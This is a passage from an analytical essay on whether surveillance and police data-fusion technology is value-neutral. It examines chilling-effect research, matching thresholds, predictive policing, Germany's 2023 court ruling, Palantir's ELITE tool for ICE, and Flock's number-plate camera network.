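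Other studies have found different results. Festic and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which teaching 500 mostly female Austrian students about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour. Another found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, rose after June 2013, which suggests that some people changed how they searched instead of giving up the search. A survey in Hong Kong found that the city's national security law had no direct chilling effect on expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they protected their privacy better and became more politically active on Facebook.

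The clearest recent effect comes from Kazakhstan, an authoritarian state where the government has repeatedly monitored internet traffic. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people there. A randomly chosen group read a reminder that the state could access information about their online activity, and they were 3.3 percentage points more likely than the others to leave politically sensitive questions unanswered. The effect was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among the rest. Karpa attributes this difference to better-informed people recognising more easily which answers are dangerous.

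The studies indicate that surveillance probably has a small chilling effect in democracies, but they don't establish a large one. They mostly measure the effect of a single reminder of surveillance or a single news event, so they provide little evidence about people who have lived under surveillance all their lives. Even a small effect can matter if it falls on the same few people, such as those who would have gone to a demonstration or looked up a radical group.

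### The dummy camera

Suppose a council puts up an empty camera housing with a blinking red light, and fewer people gather in the square. A defender of neutrality can argue that the box records nothing, so the change must come from people's belief that they are being watched. If that belief has the same effect when the camera works, the camera's design seems to play no part in deterring people.

The research on chilling supports the first half of this reply. PRISM had been running for years before June 2013, and Wikipedia readers reacted when they heard about it. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), which models mathematically when people hide their dissent, treats the disclosure as making people more aware of surveillance without changing what the government tolerated or how severely it punished. Karpa's reminder also added no surveillance.

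There is less evidence that a false sign of watching works as well as a real one. In a 2006 experiment at Newcastle University, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts alternated pictures of flowers and eyes above an honesty box for coffee money. People paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes. But two meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues in 2017 found no evidence that such cues make people more generous. A dummy camera is more convincing than a photograph of eyes, so these findings don't settle whether it works as well as a real camera.

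Even a dummy camera that works perfectly depends on real ones. In a town where everyone knew that no camera had ever recorded anything, an empty housing would frighten nobody. Counterfeit banknotes work the same way, since people accept them only because genuine notes exist. The dummy's effect therefore shows what people have learned to expect from working cameras. Somebody also designed the dummy to make people feel watched, so it is hardly neutral.

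The case of a hidden camera separates the two harms:

| | People believe a camera is watching | People don't |
|---|---|---|
| **It records** | They may change their behaviour, and police can search the footage | Police can search the footage |
| **It doesn't record** | They may change their behaviour | Neither |

Belief explains only the left-hand column. The power to search, which the cost estimates measure, depends entirely on what the device can do. Secrecy would prevent chilling, but only by keeping people ignorant of a power that others hold over them. A tenant who finds a landlord's camera in the bedroom becomes distressed only after finding it, but nobody would blame the tenant for looking.

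Klenk's account easily covers dummy cameras because it makes affordances depend on how people respond, but this also makes unfounded fears a problem for it. Some people might avoid a street because they think its phone mast reads minds, and it would be odd to conclude that the mast embodies surveillance. A reasonable limit is to count a response only if the artifact's real capabilities justify it or if someone designed the artifact to produce it. Working cameras meet the first condition and dummy cameras the second, but the mast meets neither.

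A council can't run a visible, recording camera in a public square without giving lawful visitors some reason to think twice, however honest its staff. Pitt could reply that switching a camera on is itself a use, so this chilling effect should be attributed to the council, not the camera. That is true of any particular camera, but an effect that comes with every normal use is evidence about the kind of thing the camera is. Deterrence can also be welcome, as when a camera over a shop till deters thieves. What a system deters depends largely on what it records. A camera pointed at a till records little besides purchases and thefts, while a database of everyone's searches records mostly lawful ones.

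Access rules and audit logs can reduce misuse, but they may do little about chilling effects, because the people in the database usually can't see them. Karpa also assured a randomly chosen group that encryption kept their answers confidential, but this had no detectable effect on how many sensitive questions they answered.

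## Where value choices enter a data-fusion system

Pitt asked critics to point to where they see the value. In a data-fusion system, they could point to several places, because almost every step between loading the records and showing an officer the result involves a choice. Each choice affects who is harmed by mistakes.

### Sources and matching

The earliest choice is which records to load. A police force could load only the files of people it has grounds to suspect, or everything it holds, including files on victims, witnesses and people who once reported a lost wallet. The narrow version will sometimes miss a connection, for example when a witness in one case drove the getaway car in another, and this can leave an offender free to harm someone else. Under the wide version, somebody who reported a burglary in 2019 turns up in searches about other crimes for as long as the force keeps the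 file. Loading arrests without court outcomes saves a lot of work, but it harms people whom a court later cleared, because the system shows only that they were arrested.

Matching depends on *u*, the chance that two different people agree on a field. The simplest software uses one average *u* for all surnames. In the earlier invented example that average was 0.01, and when the postcodes also agreed, the risk of joining two strangers' records was 1.3%. If both records come from a community in which one person in twenty has the same surname, the correct *u* is 0.05 and the risk rises to 6.4%, but only for members of that community. Refugees face a similar problem with dates of birth, because officials often record 1 January for people whose papers give no date.

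A system can instead calculate *u* separately for each surname and date, a method Fellegi and Sunter described in 1969. This takes slightly more computing, and hardly anyone who understood the difference would defend the cruder method.

### What the data cannot settle

Setting the threshold is a harder choice because even careful people still have to make it. Suppose police use software with two possible settings to search a million records for 200 wanted people.

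| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people it finds | 190 (95%) | 160 (80%) |
| Other people it wrongly flags | about 5,000 (0.5%) | about 500 (0.05%) |
| Chance that a flagged person is wanted | about 4% | about 24% |

Overall accuracy does not help in choosing between the two settings. The loose setting classifies 99.5% of records correctly and the strict one 99.95%, but software that never flagged anyone would classify 99.98% correctly.

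Let *W* be the harm of missing a wanted person and *F* the harm of wrongly flagging somebody else. The total harm is 10*W* + 5,000*F* under the loose setting and 40*W* + 500*F* under the strict one, so the loose setting is better only if *W* is more than 150 times *F*. Tests on past records can supply the numbers of misses and wrong flags, but not *W* or *F*. This is Rudner's point about evidence, applied to a search.

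The size of *F* depends on what happens after a flag. If a clerk spends ten minutes checking each one, the 150 extra wrong flags for each extra wanted person take 25 hours of clerical work, and the people flagged may never know. If officers stop their cars with guns drawn, the same setting is hard to defend unless the wanted people are very dangerous. A developer who ships the software with the threshold already set has therefore made a judgment about how harmful a flag is, perhaps without knowing how customers will respond to flags.

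Better software would reduce both kinds of error, but it would still need a threshold. Some systems show a ranked list instead of flagging anyone, which leaves the officer to decide how far down to read.

### Categories

The data model's categories can turn an officer's impression into a recorded fact about a person. CalGang, a gang database shared by California police forces, let officers enter people who met certain criteria, such as admitting that they belonged to a gang. The California State Auditor, in *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), found 42 people who, according to their records, were less than a year old when police entered them. For 28 of them, the listed reasons included admitting gang membership. The ages must have been typing errors, but they came to light only through an audit. The auditor also reviewed the entries for 100 people and found that police lacked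 adequate support for including 13 of them.

A different data model could store only what the officer observed, such as "seen with this man on 3 May", and have no category for gang membership. Analysts would find it slower to search and probably miss some real gang members. They get a quicker answer from the gang label, but anyone police labelled wrongly must disprove a conclusion without knowing the grounds for it.

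### Scores and feedback loops

Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *Bias in Computer Systems*, gave the standard account of how unfairness gets into software. They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, which is broader than the definition based on error rates used so far. Preexisting bias comes from attitudes and institutions that predate the system, as when police records reflect where officers preferred to patrol. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, and the single average for surnames is an example. Emergent bias appears only in use, when circumstances change or the users are not those the designers expected.

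A value choice need not involve bias. The loose threshold might flag every group at the same rate and still reflect a judgement that missing one suspect is worse than 150 wrong flags.

Scores that predict crime can combine preexisting and emergent bias. Police records contain only the crime that police came to know about. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product that predicted where crimes would occur, on police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. Survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the recorded offences clustered in a few mostly non-white and poorer areas. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to those areas, targeting Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac simulated patrols that found 20% more crime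 wherever they went, the predictions concentrated further on the same places. The company responded that its product did not use drug offences.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) explained the mathematics with a simple model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Each day one patrol goes to neighbourhood A or B, and the chance that it goes to A equals A's share of the recorded crimes. Officers add any crime they find to the record. Suppose a patrol finds crime on 55% of visits to A and 50% of visits to B. Splitting patrols in proportion to crime would send about 52% of them to A. But in the model, A's share of patrols approaches 100% in the long run, because each crime found in A makes another visit there more likely and leaves fewer chances to record crime in B.

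They also found that the software can correct for this by keeping each find with a probability equal to the share of patrols that go to the other neighbourhood. If 80% of patrols go to A, the software keeps 20% of the finds from A and 80% of those from B. This cancels out the extra finds that come from extra patrols, and A's share settles at about 52%. The developer decides whether to add such a correction.

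*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. However, the analysts may have had the same bias as the algorithm, and Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol, a predictive policing company. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) showed in a simulation based on Bogotá that an algorithm can misdirect police even if it uses only crimes that victims report, which patrols don't generate. This happens because victims in some districts report far fewer of the crimes they suffer.

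The predictions may also have been too inaccurate to have much effect. In 2023 the news site The Markup checked 23,631 of the product's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime that police later recorded. Runaway loops are well established in the models, but there is much less evidence of how often they have happened in actual policing.

### Defaults, access rights and logs

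Most users keep default settings. In an online experiment, Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82% remained donors, although changing the answer took one click. If a police search includes witnesses unless the officer unticks a box, many officers will probably search witnesses without having decided to. If the search excludes witnesses by default, officers will miss some leads for the same reason.

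Access rights involve the same trade-off between lost leads and exposure. The 9/11 Commission criticised American agencies for not sharing what they knew, and a system that limits each file to one investigating team can repeat that failure. Opening every file to every officer exposes the people in them to the least trustworthy officer.

How well audit logs protect people from misuse depends on how many searches somebody reviews. Suppose an officer makes 20 improper searches. If supervisors check a random 1% of all searches, they have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If they check 10%, the chance is about 88%. The larger review takes ten times as much of the supervisors' time, and a force that won't spend it leaves the risk with the people whom the officer looked up.

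### The German judgment on police data analysis

In February 2023 Germany's constitutional court ruled on how far police may make such choices themselves. Laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg allowed police to link separate databases and search across them. Hesse's police had been doing this thousands of times a year through hessenDATA, a platform built on Palantir's Gotham, but Hamburg's police had not yet started.

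The Federal Constitutional Court held that analysing data the police already have intrudes on the right of informational self-determination, which protects people's control over their personal data, according to its press release on the judgment, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). The court found that this intrusion affects everyone whose data the police process, and treated it as separate from the original collection. Linking records can produce knowledge that no single file contained and can come close to a full profile of a person.

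According to the court, the seriousness of the intrusion depends on the kind and amount of data and on the methods of analysis. It grows with the margin of error, the likelihood of discrimination and the difficulty of tracing how the software arrived at a link. The two laws limited neither the data nor the methods. They allowed self-learning systems and searches for mere statistical anomalies, so police could wrongly treat legally innocent people as suspects. The court required an identifiable danger to something as important as life, limb or liberty for powers that broad. It declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse's continue until September 2023 at the latest, under conditions that included leaving out data from phone surveillance and undercover investigators.

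The court accepted that data fusion could reveal signs of serious crime that police would otherwise miss, and did not reject its use. It also said the ordinary limits on reusing data might be enough if the law confined the analysis to what police could realistically have found without automation, only more slowly. That concession is questionable because, as the estimates of tracking costs suggest, speed alone changes which searches are worth making. A law that only made old methods faster could still greatly increase the number of people police look into.

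A defender of neutrality can correctly point out that the court judged two laws, not a piece of software. But the court assessed what those laws allowed, even where the technology did not yet exist, rather than whether particular officers had behaved well. Designers control most of the features that made the powers more or less intrusive.

On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister announced a legal basis for the state's own analysis system, VeRA, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Since then the federal and state governments have passed or proposed a variety of rules, and constitutional complaints are pending against two of them, according to Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*. Police in several states already use such analysis systems. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, describes plans to give the same powers to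 the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, and criticises the drafts for not specifying how to prevent discrimination and keep people in control. A further federal draft would let investigators search biometric data and run automated analyses. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, objects that its thresholds are too low and that it does not require a judge's approval.

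These essays appeared on Verfassungsblog, a German site about constitutional law. Critics wrote most of them, so they are a better guide to what is in dispute than to how the court will rule. Two of their arguments bear directly on neutrality. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) point out that the court explained in detail how lawmakers could control the severity of the intrusion, above all through the choice of datasets, and that lawmakers have made little use of these options.

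Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that the intrusion begins before anyone runs a search. Preparing the system means merging the data of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool, and Botta considers the current laws unconstitutional because they set no time limits or thresholds for storing it. If Botta is right, officers cannot undo the wrong by searching the pool responsibly. Even if nobody searches it, the people in the pool have lost the protection of separate files and depend on the restraint of whoever controls it.

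### ELITE

The US immigration agency ICE uses a Palantir tool called Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, or ELITE. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that the tool fills a map with potential deportation targets and brings up a dossier on each person. According to IBTimes UK, the dossier includes a photograph, a date of birth, a last known address and a score from 0 to 100 for how reliable that address is.

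The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, describes the tool much more modestly in its inventory of AI systems. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* says that the tool has been in operation since June 2025 and that language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants for officers to check. DHS had presumed the use to be "high-impact". Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that this class covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. DHS then decided that ELITE was not high-impact, because its output is limited to tidied address data. That may fairly describe the language model, but it leaves out the map on which the addresses appear.

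In a letter of 6 March 2026 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, Palantir (2026) wrote that the tool finds the likely addresses of specific individuals, such as people with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. It denied that the purpose was to find places where many people ICE might detain could be living. Palantir described its role as "data integration" and said that the data includes whether a court has halted someone's removal or whether their status rules it out. An officer who sees either of these in the dossier should leave the person alone.

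Sworn testimony in an Oregon lawsuit over warrantless arrests describes a broader use. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that officers used ELITE to find areas with many people who had an "immigration nexus". The term could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities, and could cover people who had since become citizens. In a letter to the department published by the Office of Rep. Goldman (2026), members of Congress quote one officer as saying of the address scores, "the app could say 100 percent, and it's wrong." According to The Daily Beast, the same officer testified that officers cannot rely on one system and that they still do their checks.

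An invented example shows how a map differs from a list of names. Suppose 200 adults live in an apartment complex and the map shows 50 people there. Each of the 50 has, on average, a 60% chance of still living there, and ICE could lawfully remove half of them. The expected number of removable residents is 15, so officers who go there are almost certain to find at least one. But the chance that any one resident they stop is removable is 7.5%. The map therefore gives officers a good reason to go to the complex but almost no reason to arrest a particular person there.

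The Oregon judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, wrote in February 2026 that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farm workers lived. The evidence against the software is less direct. The injunction restrains ICE's arrests, not its use of ELITE, and the government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. In Woodburn, officers went to an apartment complex on "intelligence" from their field office, and a number-plate check led them to the van they stopped. Another officer testified that his team had orders to aim for eight arrests a day, a target that might have led to sweeps whatever tool they used.

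Even so, most of the choices described above have a counterpart in ELITE:

- ICE receives addresses from the health department, and these include data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Patients gave those addresses in order to get care, so the cost may fall on families who now hesitate to enrol.
- "Immigration nexus" is a category broad enough to put citizens on the map. A narrower one, such as "has a final removal order", would match the purpose that Palantir described.
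- The score measures confidence in an address. An officer in a hurry could easily read a high number as confidence that the person is removable.
- Filters restrict whom the map shows, but operators can turn them off. EFF quotes a leaked user guide that tells operators to do so in order to "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset".

The last item is the hardest to reconcile with Palantir's account, because an instruction in a guide is difficult to dismiss as misuse by a rogue officer. But it is not conclusive. ICE may choose the people in a special operations dataset individually beforehand, and showing all of them would then be consistent with what Palantir wrote.

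Palantir also pointed to the platform's indelible audit log and denied building a master database. EFF replied that logs protect people only if somebody uses them to detect harm and then changes something, and noted that authoritarian regimes have kept extensive logs of their own abuses. It added that it had never alleged a single database, and that its objection was to ICE searching many sources through one interface. EFF has the better argument here because, as with pooled and federated stores, the most important question is whether anyone outside the searching agency can refuse a search. Palantir answered that data-sharing agreements and the Privacy Act govern such exchanges, but it did not identify the provision that allows this use of Medicaid data.

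The letter also quotes Palantir's code of conduct, which holds that "technology is not ethically neutral, and can be used for good or harm". The first half of that sentence rejects the neutrality thesis, but people usually offer the second half in support of it. Palantir takes a clearer position elsewhere in the letter, where it describes "thoughtful engineering choices" that can support the law of war and claims to build "rights-affirming technology". If a permanent log can embody respect for privacy, a map of everyone with an "immigration nexus" can embody some disregard for it. A company therefore cannot easily take credit for the values its engineers built into a product and also maintain that harmful effects come only from the users.

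### Are these only flaws of particular products?

A defender of neutrality could accept all of this and reply that the faults belong to CalGang or ELITE and not to the technology, because another company could build a data-fusion system with careful matching, narrow categories and strict access controls.

This is right for some of the examples. Using one average for every surname is simply a mistake, and correcting it harms nobody. The threshold is different, because tightening it leaves 30 more wanted people at large and loosening it wrongly flags another 4,500 people. As a rough test, if a repair would make nobody worse off apart from the cost of doing it, the problem was an ordinary fault. If every available setting seriously harms somebody, choosing one involves a judgment about whose interests matter more. Improving the product could improve that judgment but could not remove the need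 for it.

The objection is stronger against the claim that data fusion always carries the *same* values. Thresholds, categories and defaults can each favour the watched person, and German law could require them to. Only the joining of data is common to all of these systems. A hospital that joins a patient's own records to treat that patient uses the information for the purpose the patient gave it. When a state joins health records to immigration files, information that people supplied for one purpose becomes available for another. Function creep starts this way, and preventing it takes extra work, such as rules that tie each search to the purpose for which the data was collected. Separate files provided some of that protection, although nobody designed them to. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, argue similarly that software which makes police work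 more efficient can remove bureaucratic friction that had served as a check.

Pitt could still argue that the values belong to the people who chose the settings. But those people would then be answerable for choices that a neutral tool would not have contained, and it would matter who they were. Palantir's letter does not mention the term "immigration nexus", so it does not show whether Palantir or ICE chose the term.

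## Does generality make a platform neutral?

Palantir sells software to hospitals, manufacturers and immigration officers. Its product is a general-purpose platform, a system that many kinds of customer buy and configure for their own tasks. The platform does very little until a customer loads data and writes rules, so any values in the result seem to be the customer's. A supplier like Palantir can therefore admit that one customer's map or threshold reflects somebody's values and still deny that its platform does. This is probably the strongest modern case for neutrality, and it fits software better than the comparison with hammers does, because users don't configure hammers.

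The case has three premises:

1. The supplier sells the same platform for very different purposes.
2. If the platform embodied a moral value, it would embody that value wherever customers used it.
3. Nothing of moral importance is common to all these settings, because the customers supply the data and rules that matter.

If all three claims are true, the platform embodies no moral value. Pitt would not need this argument, because he holds that no artifact can embody values, whether general or specialised. A company that appeals to generality therefore suggests that a more specialised product might embody them.

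The second premise is plausible on Kroes and van de Poel's account, because a product's design stays the same wherever the product is used. It is false on Klenk's account, because affordances depend on the users, so one platform could embody different values in a hospital and a police station. But a supplier could accept that result, because the difference would still come from the customers. The first and third premises matter more.

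### Dual use, multiple use and configurability

People call a technology "general" for different reasons. A dual-use artifact, such as GPS, is built for one purpose but can also serve another. A multiple-use artifact, such as a spreadsheet program, serves many purposes from the start. A configurable artifact lets the customer switch functions on and off, change settings or build new functions.

Dual use gives the least support to the claim that a platform is neutral, because the original purpose still explains the design. Multiple use gives more, since there may be no single purpose. Configurability seems to give the most, because the customer finishes the design, but the supplier decides what customers can configure. If a camera system lets police keep its pictures for anything from 30 days to five years, the police have a real choice, but they can't delete the pictures after a day. Similarly,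 a supplier that makes the review of searches optional has decided that a police force may do without it.

A product can also be configurable and still do only one thing. Police might choose how long to keep number-plate readings, whom to share them with and which alerts to receive, but all these settings concern where cars have been.

### One company's software in health care and policing

In November 2023 NHS England, which runs the country's health service, chose a group led by Palantir to build its Federated Data Platform, under a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years. Hospitals use it for tasks such as filling operating theatres and planning discharges. The platform is built on Palantir's Foundry, while Hesse's police use a version of Gotham, so the first premise is only roughly true here. Still, both products are data-fusion systems with access controls and logs.

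Most of what the customer configures is different:

| | Hospital | Police force |
|---|---|---|
| Main records | Waiting lists, theatre schedules, beds | Case files, fines, vehicles |
| People in them | Patients who came for care | Suspects, victims, witnesses |
| Typical question | Who could take a cancelled operation slot? | Who has links to this suspect? |
| Likely result for the person found | An earlier operation | A visit from an officer |

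These differences support the third premise. Someone who objects that hessenDATA makes witnesses appear in search results could not make the same objection to an operating theatre schedule. The NHS platform may raise privacy problems, but different ones.

The features a platform keeps across settings still carry values. Whether the user is a police force or a hospital, an organisation compiles information about people who don't operate the system and usually can't see what it holds. Both also need a threshold for joining records. A default that suits a police force with clerks to check each match could be dangerous in a hospital, where a wrong match might show a doctor another patient's allergies.

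Generality also matters morally because it makes a platform easier to repurpose. A program that only schedules surgery can't find people by immigration status, but a customer could make a general platform do so by adding a data source, a type of link and a new group of users, without buying another product. This is not a prediction about England, where the law protects medical confidentiality and NHS England's contract lets Palantir process the data only on the health service's instructions. But patients there depend on the law and the contract, because the software's limits would not protect them. The concern is realistic, since ICE has used Medicaid addresses in ELITE for immigration enforcement.

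### Neutrality by degree

On Swoboda and Lauwaert's reading of the neutrality thesis, a technology is neutral if its design alone gives no reason to expect that using it will serve a value. Such reasons can be weak or strong, so neutrality can come in degrees, which suggests that it is better to ask how neutral a platform is than whether it is neutral. Someone who knows only how a spreadsheet program works can predict almost nothing about whom its next use will help or hurt. But knowing how a face-search engine works is enough to predict that its next use will probably identify a person who never agreed to be included in it.

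How neutral a platform is in this sense depends on how many uses it supports, how easy each one is and which ones come ready-made. The number of uses is not enough on its own, because customers may rely on some far more than others. If a platform supports ten uses and customers divide their work evenly among them, all ten matter. But if 82% of the work is police searches and each of the other nine uses accounts for 2%, the platform is mainly a police search tool, even if it is marketed as general.

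Ecologists have the same problem when they measure species diversity in a forest. One standard solution is to divide 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which gives an effective number of species. For the evenly used platform, this is 1/(10 × 0.1²), or 10. For the lopsided one, it is 1/(0.82² + 9 × 0.02²), or about 1.5.

The shares don't show why customers use the platform as they do. Police forces may want such software more than hospitals do. It therefore helps to compare the effort each use takes. If a police module works on the day a force buys it, while a hospital needs six months of engineers' time, the supplier has made one use much easier than the other.

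The measure also depends on how people describe the uses. A company that sells number-plate cameras could list finding stolen cars, missing pensioners and murder suspects as three uses, but in each case the police record the location of everyone who drives past. Anyone asking how the system treats the people it watches should count these as one use, because it does the same thing to them whatever the customer's purpose.

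### Is general research neutral about surveillance?

Researchers can also argue from generality. Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, produces methods that could be used in a hospital scanner or a border camera, so its researchers may think of their work as neutral about surveillance. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) set out to test this in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*. They collected more than 19,000 papers that appeared at the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, along with more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025.

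Six researchers first read 100 of the papers, all from 2010 or later, and 100 patents that cited them. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of human data that the technology extracts.

| What the technology extracts | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Data on body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Data on whole bodies, such as people walking | 36% | 38% |
| Data on human spaces, such as homes and streets | 18% | 16% |
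| Other data about people | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "objects" or "images" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

Ninety percent of the papers and 86% of the patents involved data about people, though the wording sometimes hid this. One paper on classifying objects never mentioned humans, but tiny print in its first figure listed "person" and "person sitting" among the categories.

The team then used software to search all the patents for words that suggest surveillance. Patents containing at least one of these words ("surveillance patents") cited 50% of the 1990s papers that had any patent citation, and 79% of those from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose from about 330 to about 1,840, mostly because patents cited 3.5 times as many papers overall. The higher share cited by surveillance patents added a factor of about 1.6. For 74% of institutions and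 83% of countries, surveillance patents cited most of the papers that had any patent citation. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT produced the most papers cited by surveillance patents, according to Trinity College Dublin.

The word search is the weaker part of the study. The list includes "hand", "office", "street" and "recommend", so a patent might count as surveillance because it contains the phrase "on the other hand". The team checked each word by reading ten patents that contained it and dropped the unreliable ones. But a word that gives a false hit in one patent out of ten has about a 35% chance of producing none in a sample that small. Without knowing how many patents on an unrelated subject such as washing machines contain at least one of the words, nobody can tell how much of the 79% comes from the subject and how much from the list.

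Even the careful reading depends on Kalluri and colleagues' broad definition of surveillance, which covers any gathering of data that someone could connect to other people. Software that helps a car brake for pedestrians probably qualifies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition that covered algorithms, such as face recognition, for watching individuals or groups. It found that papers relevant to such surveillance made up less than 10% of computer-vision research published from 2015 to 2019, and that general-purpose tasks were the most common.

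Both findings can be true. CSET counted what the papers were about, while Kalluri and colleagues' word search shows where inventors later cited them. An inventor can cite a paper on a general method in a patent for a tracking camera, so the method itself could still be neutral. But the patent study shows fairly well that the field as a whole favors some subjects. Its researchers chose faces, bodies and streets far more often than cells or crops, at least in the work that inventors found useful. Their choice of tasks made the software good at watching people, whatever each researcher intended.

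### Function creep in Flock's network

Flock Safety, the Atlanta company that Murkerson is suing along with Coweta County, is a test of the claim that customers supply the values. Flock publicises cases in which its number-plate cameras helped police catch car thieves or find missing elderly people. Thousands of agencies in 49 states can search and share the data, which Flock says its customers own, according to Associated Press' *Flock makes changes amid backlash over license plate reader network* (2026).

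Officers also used the system for other purposes. EFF obtained logs of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025. Hundreds of the searches concerned political protests, including the "No Kings" marches against the Trump administration. More than 80 agencies used stereotypes or slurs about Romani people in their searches, often without naming a suspected crime, and Delaware's state police ran nine searches about an animal-rights group. EFF also reported searches about trivial matters, such as whether a pupil lived in the right school zone or who was playing loud music.

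Even 1,000 protest searches would be fewer than one in 10,000 of the total. But the logs contain only the reasons officers typed, and those can be worthless. In one Oklahoma case, a deputy searched for a car and entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" when all he knew was that it had a California number plate. The logged figures are therefore the minimum number of protest searches, and the true number is unknown.

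This is function creep, the gradual extension of a system to purposes other than its original one. The same search finds a stolen car and a protester's car, so only the people searching and their reasons had to change, without any alteration to the cameras.

Immigration enforcement tested whether customers controlled their data. Stanley (2025) reports in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* that in May 2025 it emerged that local officers were running national searches for ICE. Flock answered that ICE had no direct access and that customers controlled their own data. This answer was consistent with what the local officers had done, but it did not help a town whose data an officer in another state had searched for ICE.

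The border agency CBP had its own access to Flock cameras. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More Than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reported that one police department had not known or understood that it was sharing data with the agency. In *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted that the company had run pilots with two federal agencies and had made public statements that "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". Flock stopped these pilots that August. A copy of Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data with ICE?* lists seven federal pilots going back to 2021.

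A customer can hardly set the rules for a system it doesn't understand. In April 2026 Flock's security chief told the council in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, that the system did not create a heat map of a person's movements. The council approved a contract, learned otherwise the next morning and withdrew its approval that day. Flock later conceded that the system maps where its cameras have photographed a vehicle over a period of up to a month, but called the dispute a "minor nuance". Marlow and Stanley, who give this account in *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils* (2026), work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against the cameras.

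In August 2026 Langley apologised for officers' abuses, and Flock announced several changes, most of which police must adopt by 1 January 2027:

- The standard period for keeping data falls from 30 days to seven, unless it is evidence in a numbered case.
- Officers must enter a case code before each search, and the system flags emergency overrides for review.
- Every police customer must use an audit tool that locks out anyone who searches abnormally, pending an internal review.
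- Customers can choose the types of offence for which outside agencies may search their data, so a city can block immigration searches.

These changes should help, though each has a gap. Keeping data for only seven days limits how far back a stalker can look, but an officer who searches for a former partner's car every week still gets every reading. An officer can enter the code of an unrelated case, although that would leave a false record for an auditor to find. Blocking immigration searches works only if outsiders give the real reason for a search. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, a public-interest firm that litigates over the cameras, called the changes "window dressing" because police officers still decide whom to search for without a judge's approval.

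The changes also weaken the neutrality argument. Langley said they would turn optional guardrails into mandatory ones and let each community use the system in line with its own values. If Flock can require a case code now, it was also Flock's decision to leave the code optional before. A driver from another town or state has no say in the values of the community whose camera photographs the car.

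American courts and politicians have not settled what to do about the network. In October 2026 Judge Sara Hill ruled that the Oklahoma deputy's search violated the driver's constitutional rights because the deputy had no warrant, and she called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance". A month earlier, a federal judge in California had decided that searching Flock's database is not a "search" in the constitutional sense (Reason, *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights*, 2026). Flock expects higher courts to overturn Hill's ruling (Constantin, *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*, 2026).

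By August, more than 50 agencies or local governments had cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off their cameras since the start of the year. Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026) counted at least nine bills in November. Murkerson wants to represent everyone whose car Georgia police searched for without recording an investigative reason (Torpey, *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him*, 2026). A suit reported on 3 December alleges that Flock let federal and out-of-state officers search Californian data, which state law forbids (Richards, *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE*, 2026).

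### What generality establishes

The third premise of the argument from generality is false for Flock. Its customers could choose how long to keep data and whom to share it with, but all of them recorded every passing car and made its movements searchable. This tracking matters morally whether a search finds a kidnapper or a protester.

The premise is closer to the truth for a platform like Foundry. Knowing only that an organisation uses it, nobody could guess whether the organisation is scheduling operations or tracking suspects. Much of the moral judgement therefore depends on how the platform is configured, and it is a mistake to condemn a hospital's theatre schedule because police use similar software. But customers don't do all the configuring, since suppliers choose the defaults, build the ready-made modules and often send engineers to help. The part that all customers share may not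 be harmless either, because the ability to join any data to any other makes it easy to change a system's purpose later.

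## Does a developer's responsibility depend on neutrality?

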